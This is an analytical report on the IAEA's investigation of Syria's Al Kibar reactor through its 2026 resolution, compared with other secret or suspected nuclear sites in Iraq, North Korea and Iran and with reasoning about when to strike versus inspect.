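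Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's Atomic Energy Commission bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents said it was for acid filtration. After the strike, the commission stopped the remaining deliveries. The IAEA considered this evidence suspicious but not conclusive. It was equally careful about traces of graphite and stainless steel from the site, because the graphite particles were too small for laboratories to test whether they were pure enough for a reactor, and the steel had other uses.

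The agency also produced a better estimate of the reactor's size. It estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels and 79 access ports, or nearly 11 channels per port, and a power of 25 megawatts or possibly more. The holes that Jeffrey Lewis had counted in the American photograph were therefore probably ports, not single channels, which would explain why they were a poor guide to how much plutonium the reactor could make.

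The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It explained in a footnote that safeguards cannot provide absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance, so it has to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. It could not draw any inferences about the three other places.

In the same report, the agency settled a different uranium question in Syria after being given access. In 2008 and 2009, inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a small declared research reactor in Damascus. Sampling contradicted Syria's first two explanations. Syria then said that staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound there, using ore concentrate from a plant at Homs. Inspectors visited Homs on 1 April 2011 and took samples, and less than eight weeks later the IAEA reported that its findings did not contradict this account.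 By then, the agency had been writing to Syria for nearly three years without getting a second visit to Al Kibar.

### Why the IAEA did not demand a special inspection

On 9 June 2011 the IAEA's board voted to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. Russia and China, which can both veto action in the Council, voted against. In February 2012 Syria told the agency that it would reply in detail later because of the security situation. According to the IAEA, Syria had still not done so eleven years later.

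The Institute for Science and International Security called for a special inspection in 2010 and again in February 2011. In Nuclear Engineering International, Chaim Braun of Stanford University gave two reasons why IAEA staff never requested one. If inspectors had found little, states might have taken special inspections less seriously. If they had found something incriminating, the discovery could have caused political trouble inside Syria and harmed early peace talks between Syria and Israel.

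The first worry was reasonable, since Syria had had almost four years to clean up. But inspectors who sampled the three related places in 2024 still found uranium at one of them, so a special inspection in 2011 would have had a good chance of finding it too, if Syria had let the inspectors in. If Syria had refused, the board could have found the country in non-compliance for that reason, an outcome close to the actual one.

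### The case against a reactor

Some of the doubters had relevant experience, including Yousry Abushady, who was a specialist on North Korean reactors and a section head in the IAEA's safeguards department. Porter writes in *How Syrian-Nuke Evidence Was Faked* that Abushady watched the American video in 2008, quickly concluded that Israel had misled the CIA, and told the IAEA's two most senior officials.

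In an Egyptian television interview, he objected that the Yongbyon reactor building was 50 metres high and the Syrian one only about 10, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Official Disputes The Box* (2009). He claimed to have found 30 to 40 errors in the American briefing but explained only this one in the interview. His comparison ignores the underground part of the Syrian building, which the IAEA took into account when it estimated the dimensions.

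The objections about water were more serious, because no reactor of this type can run without cooling. Porter (2017) quotes Abushady asking how a gas-cooled reactor could work in a desert without a cooling tower. Abushady also asked how pumps could push river water about 1,000 metres and still drive it through the heat exchangers. Robert Kelley, a former senior IAEA inspector in Iraq, saw no equipment for treating the water before it reached the building. River water carries silt, which can clog heat exchangers.

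Al Kibar used water from the Euphrates for cooling and had no cooling tower. Most of Britain's later gas-cooled graphite reactors stood on coasts or estuaries and had no towers either. The IAEA noted that known reactors of this type vary in their cooling, the size of their cores and how much of the building is underground.

Distance is not much of an obstacle either. Lifting one cubic metre of water a second by 50 metres, a generous allowance here for the slope and for friction in the pipe, takes

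1,000 × 9.8 × 50 ≈ 490,000 watts,

or about half a megawatt before losses in the pumps. Syria had one pump house at the river and another at the site, and the inspectors found all the pumps working.

Kelley's question about silt was harder to answer from a distance. Power stations on muddy rivers use screens and settling tanks. American analysts believed that Al Kibar's cooling water passed through an underground tank, and the IAEA said that the site also had a supply of treated water, but neither point explained how Syria would have kept the heat exchangers clean. SIPRI's 2015 paper on the water supply also treated cooling as an essential test of the claim that the building was a reactor.

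Excavation and the discovery of the fuel in 2026 largely ended the dispute. In August inspectors confirmed that the newly uncovered cooling works were consistent with a reactor's. By then they had also seen tonnes of natural uranium metal in finished, clad fuel rods. Missile plants don't use such rods, and neither do ordinary power reactors, which usually run on enriched uranium oxide.

Iran still objects to how the IAEA reached its earlier conclusion. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) argues that the agency should not rely solely on satellite images, third-party information and uncorroborated inferences. In 2011 the agency also had other evidence, including its own samples and what its inspectors had seen at the site. Iran's general point is still worth taking seriously, because one correct conclusion does not make such inferences reliable in other cases, and Syria's refusals kept the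 agency from checking this one for fifteen years.

### Earlier claims about fuel plants and hidden uranium

By 2011 outsiders had located the three related sites. Nuclear Engineering International identified them as Marj as Sultan, near Damascus; Masyaf, a large military storage site; and a site of unknown purpose near the town of Iskandariyah. Analysts suspected that Marj as Sultan had housed a small plant for converting uranium into uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate product in making metal fuel.

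The IAEA's September 2026 report largely confirmed this. As quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, it linked one site to "conversion and/or fuel fabrication activities", which fits the suspicion about Marj as Sultan. Syria had used the second site to store construction material temporarily. It had used the third for a similar purpose, but had also planned reprocessing there. American officials had found no sign of this by 2008.

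In January 2013 several journalists received the same tip, that Syria had hidden about 50 tonnes of uranium near Damascus and might send it to Iran. Hibbs (2013), in *Assad's Uranium Inventory*, guessed that the tip referred to Marj as Sultan, the only one of the three sites that was in a Damascus suburb. A website had reported that Syrian rebels had found uranium at a different site, north of the city. The *Financial Times* reported that somebody was gradually removing a large orchard near Marj as Sultan "for no apparent reason". Hibbs was not persuaded, because as far as he knew nobody looking for the uranium had seen any.

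In *Will ISIS Gain Control of Syria's Nuclear Assets?*, Albright (2015) repeated the figure of 50 tonnes of uranium after the armed group Islamic State had captured Al Kibar. He calculated that this would be enough for at least three to five bombs if enriched to weapon grade.

The tip correctly placed a large stock near Damascus, and its figure was fairly close to the 55 tonnes of fuel rods that inspectors later counted. But the source could have reached that figure without seeing the rods, by assuming that Al Kibar was a copy of Yongbyon's reactor, which holds about 50 tonnes of uranium. Hibbs's guess about the location was probably wrong, because the IAEA described the store that Syria declared in 2026 as a new site, and inspectors had already visited all three related places in 2024.

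The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Syria was using the leftover material to build an underground reactor at Qusayr, but this claim has found no support. nonews2read's *As Israel fetes nuclear reactor strike, is Syria building another?* (2018) describes a later study of satellite images, which showed that somebody had dug out large amounts of limestone and tried to hide it. A 2012 image showed a mobile drilling rig that could have reached groundwater for cooling. All of this would also fit an ordinary military tunnel. In 2026 the IAEA listed the undeclared facilities it had confirmed in Syria, and Al Kibar was the only reactor among them.

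### Samples from 2024

The first breakthrough came in March 2024, when Grossi met Bashar al-Assad in Damascus and they agreed to try to clear up the old questions. Inspectors took samples at two of the three related sites in late June and at the third in October. Rebels overthrew Assad that December.

The IAEA reported to its board in 2025 that laboratories had found many particles of processed natural uranium in samples from one of the three places. Some were consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. The new Syrian government said it had no information that might explain the particles. On 4 June 2025 President Ahmad al-Sharaa promised Grossi full transparency, and the next day inspectors returned to the place to take more samples.

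The uranium particles from the bombed reactor site were collected during the June 2008 visit. The 2024 samples came from three related locations, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) correctly reports. News reports have often confused the two. AFP's *UN atomic watchdog says found tons of nuclear material at Syria site* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer and Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) all place the 2024 samples at the reactor. The distinction matters because the 2024 samples are separate evidence, pointing to work on fuel away from the bombed building.

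### Site 99

In August 2026 Axios' *Scoop* reported that Israel had been closely monitoring another site, which its officials called Site 99, for two years. Two Israeli officials said that Assad's government had stored nuclear material from the Al Kibar project there. Israel bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell, to keep people out, and threatened to bomb the site again if the material stayed or if Syria tried to reach it.

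American and Israeli officials discussed the problem for more than a year. When the Americans eventually raised it with Syria, Syrian officials said they had not known that the site held nuclear material. In the summer of 2026, Israel detected movements in the area and suspected that Syria was trying to reach the material, perhaps with Turkish help. The United States asked Israel to hold back and brought in the IAEA.

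On 17 July Syria declared the site in a letter to the IAEA and invited inspectors. Its foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said Syria had done this "of our own free will". The IAEA had not demanded the letter, but if Axios is right, it followed American diplomacy and an Israeli threat.

Remote monitoring and intelligence therefore deserve a good share of the credit. Israel knew which site mattered before Syria's new rulers did, and could tell when people were moving near its entrances, though that movement did not show what they were doing there. Officials had only a rough idea of what the site contained. It is unclear how Israel first learned what was inside, because the Israeli prime minister's office declined to comment.

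An American official told Axios that the material included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, and "leftovers" from Al Kibar. Inspectors found uranium metal, most of it in finished fuel rods. Yellowcake could have been meant for several kinds of nuclear programme, whereas the rods suited a reactor like the one Israel had bombed.

### What inspectors found in August 2026

Grossi visited Syria on 17 and 18 August with a team of senior inspectors. By his later account, the team could get to the uranium only by knocking down walls and squeezing through tight passageways. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) also quotes him describing "boxes scattered all over the place".

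Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* places the store outside Damascus. Some outlets put it in Deir ez-Zor, Al Kibar's province, probably because Grossi visited both places on the same trip. Damascus and Deir ez-Zor are hundreds of kilometres apart, and the joint Syria-IAEA statement listed the two locations separately. Axios links the store with Site 99, which is almost certainly the same place. Grossi's team also visited a location with large quantities of graphite connected with Al Kibar. In 2009 Othman denied that inspectors had found any graphite at the bombed site.

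Grossi at first spoke of "a few tons" of nuclear material and said inspectors still had to make a full inventory. They eventually verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. If the reactor was about the size of Yongbyon's, the rods would have been enough for one full load. That amount is consistent with Grossi's statement in September that the reactor had been "almost completed".

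Inspectors visited two other sites on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment. On 29 August they returned to Al Kibar, where Syrian workers were digging up what their predecessors had buried, and saw the cooling works.

### The September report and the board's decision

The IAEA sent its report to member states on 1 September. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), the agency had resolved all its outstanding questions about Syria. It established that Assad's government had failed to declare three facilities: the reactor, a plant in Syria that made the fuel, and the store. Syria had since supplied the missing accounts and design information.

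The agency's 2026 list of undeclared facilities includes a "nuclear reactor under construction" without qualification, and the agency confirmed the type as gas-cooled with graphite. It used the weaker phrase "consistent with" only for the cooling works. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026), written a week after the report, makes the agency sound less certain. It says the report confirmed that the site was "very likely" a reactor, which is the wording of 2011.

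On 9 September the board adopted a resolution, proposed by Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, stating that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. The board had divided over Syria in 2011, but this time no state objected. *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that people outside the room could hear applause. Five days later Syria said that the decision closed a 15-year file and opened a new phase of cooperation, according to *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (SANA, 2026).

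The uranium is staying in Syria for now. Axios reported in August that the IAEA would soon remove it, but Syria insisted on keeping custody. Grossi said the decision was Syria's. Inspectors have installed cameras where the uranium is stored, and Grossi said the agency wants to know where the material is "until the last gram". Logan Mintz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told Liechtenstein that the metal is not directly usable in a bomb, but that a covert programme could use it to make plutonium.

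The board's decision ended the safeguards case before all the technical work was complete. Excavation was continuing, and the IAEA was still waiting for results from some of its latest samples. The Nordic and Baltic states (2026) said they looked forward to receiving those results. The Institute for Science and International Security said the report confirmed much but did not establish the project's full scope or North Korea's role in it. Grossi said nobody had assigned him to investigate the North Korean link further.

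There is also no independent way to check that 73 tonnes is all Syria had. The IAEA lacks continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material was, for the years before August 2026. Al Majalla reports that nobody has recovered the programme's technical records, and that it is still unclear when Syria made the rods or who looked after them after General Suleiman, who ran the project, died. Counting what remained would not reveal whether somebody took a few tonnes during the civil war.

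| Evidence | What it established | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | When Syria built and cleared Al Kibar; the reactor-like layout of the ruin; the changes to the water pipes | Whether the building was definitely a reactor; what was inside the related sites |
| Samples | Processed natural uranium at Al Kibar in 2008 and at a related site in 2024 | How the particles got there; how much uranium Syria had |
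| Informants and spies | What the reactor looked like inside; which other sites to investigate | The exact amount and form of the hidden uranium |
| Syrian cooperation | About 73 tonnes of uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods; that Syria had made the fuel | When Syria made it; whether any is missing; North Korea's full role |
| Excavation | Cooling works consistent with a reactor | What else is still buried at the site |

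## Other sites that were missed, found or wrongly suspected

At Al Kibar, satellites photographed the building years before foreign governments worked out what it was. Seven other well-documented cases, in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, can help show whether this was typical. Analysts overlooked an Iraqi enrichment programme that employed thousands of people, and they wrongly suspected that a set of empty tunnels in North Korea contained a nuclear plant.

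### Enrichment that analysts overlooked

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, for years before the 1991 Gulf War. They saw only two reactors, a small store and a laboratory for making fuel, because they could enter only places where Iraq had declared nuclear material. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA team, said they discovered "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha where safeguards inspectors had never been before", according to a commentary by Chen Zak for the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq had done most of its secret development work there. Inspectors eventually counted thirty sites with nuclear activities in Iraq, which had declared only one.

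One of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic enrichment. The United States had used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it for bomb production because other methods were cheaper. A machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge q, accelerates them through a voltage V and sends them through a magnetic field of strength B. The field bends their path into a circle of radius

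r = √(2mV ÷ q) ÷ B,

where m is the mass of the atom. Uranium-238 is about 1.3 per cent heavier than uranium-235, so its circle is about 0.64 per cent wider. Iraq's larger machines had a radius of about 1.2 metres. After half a circle, the two streams of atoms are about 15 millimetres apart, far enough for separate containers to collect them.

American analysts did not expect anybody to use calutrons again. Iraq's main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, received its electricity through buried cables, so it had no overhead lines to indicate how much power it used. American aircraft bombed the plant during the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report to President George W. Bush on intelligence failures, analysts judged in November 1990 that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s.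 They had detected no coordinated weapons programme. After the war they learned, partly from defectors, that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anybody had expected.

Inspectors visited Tarmiya in May 1991 but could not establish what the damaged halls had been for. Then an Iraqi defector described calutrons to the Americans, and satellite images showed workers moving large metal discs, which experts recognised as parts of the magnets. In late June inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying the equipment and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. Satellites helped track the equipment once someone had explained what it was.

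North Korea's first known enrichment hall, at Yongbyon, was also in a complex that analysts watched closely. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010 it invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear-weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and showed him a modern hall inside the complex's fuel-making plant. His hosts said that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges, and that they had started work on it in April 2009 and finished only days before his visit.

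The United States had accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme in 2002, so Hecker expected to see only a few small groups of centrifuges. Satellites had photographed the building many times, but from above the conversion looked like the renovation of an old factory, and there was little heat or electricity use to reveal it.

Hecker's visit established that the hall was a centrifuge plant, but he could not confirm from a viewing window that the centrifuges were running. His hosts said the plant's capacity was 8,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200 units, so at that capacity the plant could have made roughly 40 kilograms a year. It could also have served its stated purpose of making fuel for the small power reactor that North Korea was building nearby.

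Hecker also doubted that North Korea could have built such a plant in about eighteen months without practising somewhere else, which suggested that at least one more site remained undiscovered. In 2013, satellite images showed that the building had roughly doubled in area. Analysts could interpret the extension as a probable doubling of capacity because they had known since 2010 what was inside. Without that knowledge, it would have looked like more factory space.

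### Iranian plants found before they started operating

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. Researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security then bought commercial satellite images and concluded that Natanz was more likely a centrifuge plant. The images showed two underground halls, each covering about three hectares, which the builders had not finished burying. American intelligence reportedly knew about the site before the announcement, and the source of the exiles' information is still disputed.

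The Institute published the images in December 2002. In a commentary on newly published images of two Iranian sites, evidently these, Zak argues that only an on-site inspection could determine exactly what the sites were for. Zak also writes that the IAEA visited Iran four times between 1991 and 2002, at the government's invitation, to look for undeclared work. Iran and the agency agreed in advance on the dates, places and equipment. To avoid seeming distrustful, the inspectors did not use satellite-navigation receivers, which would have shown whether they were at the places they had asked to see. Iran then presented the lack of findings as proof of its innocence.

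Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited Natanz in February 2003. He saw a pilot plant with about 160 finished centrifuges and empty halls designed for more than 50,000. Iran did not feed uranium gas into a centrifuge there until June. Environmental sampling later in 2003 found particles of highly enriched uranium at the site, which contradicted Iran's claim to have developed its centrifuges without foreign help. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts bought through foreign middlemen. The IAEA later traced many of the particles to Pakistan, an origin that satellite images could not have shown.

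The Fordow enrichment plant, inside a mountain near Qom, was also unfinished when its existence became public. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years. American officials said they had first noticed tunnelling at a military base and had needed other intelligence to conclude that the tunnels were for centrifuges. They believed Iran had sent the letter because it had learned that the site had been discovered.

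Inspectors entered Fordow in late October, about a month after the announcement. They found space for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. American officials argued that 3,000 machines were far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make about one bomb's worth of uranium a year. Iran replied that it wanted a protected plant that could keep enriching if somebody bombed Natanz, and the hall was consistent with both explanations.

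Satellite images were better evidence of when Iran had started. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA's commercial images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The date mattered legally because Iran had accepted the rule requiring states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it, then announced in March 2007 that it no longer applied the rule. The IAEA said Iran could not withdraw on its own. Even if it could, deciding to build the plant before March 2007 without reporting it would have broken the rule. However, the earlier digging alone did not prove that the tunnels were already meant for enrichment.

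### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US intelligence suspected an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon. A hidden reactor would have broken North Korea's 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme. Satellite images showed extensive tunnelling. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*, South Korean reports also described a large military force and an artificial lake surrounded by high-voltage wire. They estimated the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, big enough for a graphite reactor of around 200 megawatts.

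That October, a South Korean opposition politician claimed that North Korea was building reactors and a reprocessing plant there and would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year. He based this on the presence of elite engineers, the electrical wiring and a dam to store water. A reactor would need all of these, but so would many other large underground projects.

North Korea said it stored food at the site and asked for $300 million to allow a visit, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. It eventually accepted food aid instead. The US government insisted that it was giving the food for purely humanitarian reasons, the Arms Control Association reported, though it also agreed to support a potato-growing project.

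Fourteen Americans arrived at the site on 20 May 1999. After an orientation tour, they spent two days measuring and filming all the tunnels, and they also examined the dams and the electrical substation. According to the State Department's statement, which appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no sign that anybody had ever installed equipment. According to FAS, the government concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished, and that its size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor. The analysts had correctly identified the tunnels but wrongly suspected that they held, or would soon hold, a reactor.

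The visit did not reveal what North Korea had intended. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports that State Department spokesman James Rubin said construction had not reached the stage when anything except building equipment would be expected. The US government also thought that the tunnels could house a nuclear plant after substantial changes. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) records that a US team returned a year later and found the tunnels still unfinished and empty.

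### More images mistaken for more activity in Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that neither was true. The agencies had based the nuclear judgement mainly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which most of them thought were for centrifuges but which were probably for rockets, while they had based the chemical judgement mainly on satellite images.

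According to the WMD Commission, analysts saw distinctive tanker trucks, called Samarra-type trucks, in images of Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had used these trucks to move chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War, so the analysts took them as a sign that the depots were handling chemical weapons again. They saw so many shipments that they thought Iraq must already have distributed the weapons to its forces. From this they concluded that Iraq had added to its stocks within the past year and must have restarted production.

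Each step depended on the one before. If each of three such steps has an 80 per cent chance of being right, assuming the previous one is, the chance that all three are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

or about even. The commission criticised analysts for failing to carry the uncertainty of each step forward to the next. In this case the first step was wrong. The commission points out that the trucks could have been carrying water or been there in case of fire. After the war, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency re-examined images of the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the most suspicious sites, with the help of information from inspections and interviews with its former commanders. It concluded that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and transport.

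Analysts also believed that the shipments had increased from March 2002, the month the United States began photographing Baghdad and suspected weapons sites more intensively. The number of images taken for this purpose more than doubled over 2001 and 2002. Not every analyst knew about the change. The commission concluded that the apparent increase in activity "may have been due, at least in part", to the extra images.

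Suppose tanker trucks visit a depot on one day in ten. If satellites photograph it on 10 days in a season, analysts will see trucks about once on average. If satellites photograph it on 25 days the next season, analysts will see trucks two or three times, even though the number of visits has not changed. Analysts can correct for this by comparing the share of images that show trucks, which is about 10 per cent in both seasons. But this requires earlier images, and satellites had not regularly photographed Al Musayyib before March 2002 because nobody had connected it with chemical or biological weapons.

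Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites and had found no evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had checked buildings that satellite images showed Iraq had built or repaired since 1998 and found no sign of nuclear work in them. Remote monitoring had given reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the inspectors correctly concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. The American government did not accept their conclusion, and the invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke.

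The surprise of 1991 contributed to the mistake in 2002. The WMD Commission says the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme strongly influenced later assessments. Some analysts began treating contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. For example, when Iraq said the aluminium tubes were for rockets, they regarded this as a cover story. Almost no evidence could then have persuaded them that Iraq had no programme.

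### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran said in 2020 that the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, were for assembling centrifuges, but analysts still cannot confirm this. Western intelligence agencies suspect that Iran is also building a secret enrichment plant there, according to *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran.

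A CSIS study of the mountain, published in September 2026, combines six years of radar and optical images. Undisturbed desert looks dark in radar images, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright because they reflect more of the signal back. The optical images show freshly exposed soil. Both showed heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, followed by 21 quieter months. From January 2026, every road on the site became brighter in the radar images while the amount of bare soil fell, which suggests that workers were paving and using the roads more than digging new ground.

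A sharper image from 9 July 2026 showed new concrete on the roads and around the tunnel entrances, and that the heaps of excavated rock were shrinking. CSIS concluded that Iran had probably moved from digging tunnels to fitting them out.

The study gives three possible purposes for the site: assembling centrifuges, enriching uranium, and other weapons-related work, such as making uranium metal. Israeli intelligence had reportedly told the Americans that Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. It saw only construction vehicles and no increase in guards, which suggested that the site was not yet ready to enrich uranium. But each image records only a moment, and the analysts wrote that they would need to study daily activity to learn how the site was used. The rock heaps also do not show how deep the tunnels are, because a tunnel that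 slopes down produces as much rock as a level one of the same size.

Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, made a similar point in September 2025, when he said that satellite images were not enough to determine what was happening at the mountain and that IAEA inspectors should check. Rodgers's *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* points out that Pezeshkian's government was keeping those inspectors out.

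A year later, in September 2026, Grossi said that images showed movement around the site but that the agency had no "concrete information" about what was happening there, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). On 26 November President Donald Trump said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" at the mountain, but that it would definitely hit the site if it attacked Iran again. Iran said no nuclear activity was taking place there, according to Cook's *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (2026). None of these statements establishes what the tunnels are for. The IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

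By then analysts were also examining a newer tunnel site at Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security dates the first visible work there to December 2025. An image from 24 November 2026 shows at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. The Institute said a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out", but that is true of almost any large tunnel site, so it is weak evidence that this one is nuclear. Sam Lair, who had helped measure the new enrichment hall at Yongbyon, told Cook that it was too early to tell, but that the site could be a missile base because its entrances resemble those at other Iranian bases.

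At Isfahan, by contrast, the IAEA knows the plant's purpose but not its exact location. Iran told the agency about the new enrichment plant in June 2025, but inspectors had to cancel their visit because Israeli strikes began on the day it was due. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites Five Months After the 12-Day War* (2025) places it inside the tunnel complex at Isfahan, but nobody has confirmed this on the ground.

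### Comparing the cases

The table shows how outsiders answered, or failed to answer, each of the four questions about a site. Al Kibar is included for comparison.

| Case | Is there a site? | What is it? | Is it operating? | What is it producing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme, 1991 | Some sites known, many missed | Missed until a defector and inspectors identified it | Missed before the war | Inspectors established the output after the war |
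| Yongbyon enrichment hall, 2010 | Building known from images | Missed until North Korea showed it to Hecker | Hecker could not confirm | Only North Korea's stated capacity |
| Natanz, 2002 | Exiles named it; images showed it | Images suggested centrifuges; inspectors confirmed | Inspectors found it unfinished | Nothing yet |
| Fordow, 2009 | Intelligence agencies found it | Other intelligence, then inspectors | Inspectors found no centrifuges | Nothing yet |
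| Kumchang-ri, 1999 | Images showed tunnels | Wrongly suspected; US visitors found them empty | No | Nothing |
| Iraqi depots, 2002 | Known from images | Wrongly linked to chemical weapons | Extra images probably mistaken for extra activity | Wrongly judged to include new chemical weapons |
| Pickaxe Mountain, late 2026 | Iran announced it; images located it | Unresolved | Probably not enriching, according to CSIS | Unknown |
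| Al Kibar, 2007 | Images showed the building | Ground photographs, confirmed by excavation in 2026 | Not yet operating | Nothing yet |

Al Kibar was typical in that finding the building was easier than establishing its purpose. In nearly every case, outsiders could be confident of a site's purpose only after someone supplied information from inside the site or the programme. Natanz is a partial exception, because outside researchers identified its likely purpose from images, but they knew where to look only because the exiles had named the place.

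Confirmation took unusually long at Al Kibar: nineteen years. Syria had demolished the building before the only early visit. By contrast, inspectors reached Fordow about one month after it became public and Natanz after about six months, and American visitors reached Kumchang-ri after about nine months.

These cases cannot be used to calculate how often satellites, or intelligence agencies generally, detect secret facilities. The detection rate is

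facilities found ÷ (facilities found + facilities never found),

and nobody knows the last number. Suppose that outsiders have found five secret plants. If there were no others, the rate is 100 per cent. If five more remain hidden, it is 50 per cent, and if twenty more do, it is 20 per cent. The table would look the same in all three situations, because it can include only sites that somebody eventually discovered. A similar table drawn up in 2023 would have left out Syria's store of uranium metal, even though the uranium was probably already there.

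This selection effect may also exaggerate how reliably informants come forward. A site that looks ordinary from above never enters the table unless its purpose is revealed, so the table mostly contains sites where somebody talked or stole documents, or where the government chose to reveal the site. Sites that remain secret may have had no such source.

The table can't provide a false-alarm rate either, because its list of false alarms is incomplete. Kumchang-ri became famous because the United States negotiated for months to send a team there. Analysts presumably drop many other suspicions after a second image or a telephone call, without telling the public.

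Post-war Iraq offers the closest thing to a full count of a country's nuclear sites, because inspectors had exceptional powers and years to use them. They identified thirty sites, compared with one that Iraq had declared, which shows how much a state could hide from the inspections of the 1980s. But the count covers only one country and measures what Iraq failed to declare. Calculating a detection rate for satellites would also require knowing which of the thirty sites American analysts had recognised as nuclear before the war.

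## Choosing between a strike and an inspection

By the summer of 2007 the American and Israeli governments both believed the building at Al Kibar was a reactor, but they disagreed about what to do. Before a government bombs a site, it has to judge how dangerous the site could become and how soon, what an attack might lead to, and whether inspectors could deal with the problem instead.

### How sure a government needs to be

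A simple calculation shows how these judgements fit together. Suppose that destroying a real weapons reactor would prevent an amount of harm H. Any strike has a cost S, mainly the risk of war, and bombing an innocent building has an extra cost E. If p is the probability that the site is a weapons reactor, a strike is better than doing nothing when

pH > S + (1 − p)E, which means p > (S + E) ÷ (H + E).

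With H at 100, S at 20 and E at 30, the government should be at least 38 per cent sure before it strikes. If the risk of war is three times as great, that threshold rises to 69 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and the formula leaves out inspection, which might remove the danger with less harm. But it shows that once a government is certain what a building is, the decision depends on whether H is greater than S. More pictures of the building would do little to help the government estimate the risk of war.

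The argument in Washington was mostly of this kind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, Robert Gates, then defence secretary, recalls that everybody agreed they could find no other explanation for the building. He still opposed bombing it, while Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to do so.

International law traditionally allows a state to strike first only if an attack on it is imminent and only force can prevent that attack. Spector and Cohen, in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, thought few people could argue that the strike on Al Kibar met this standard, because Syria was still some way from producing plutonium.

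### The case for bombing the reactor

Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, told the White House that every Israeli policymaker who had seen the evidence agreed that the reactor "had to go away". According to Abrams, who took notes at the president's meetings on the subject, the main reason for urgency was that bombing the reactor once it was running could have scattered radioactive material into the wind and the Euphrates. Fresh natural uranium is only weakly radioactive, but a running reactor splits uranium atoms into fragments that are far more radioactive and build up in the fuel.

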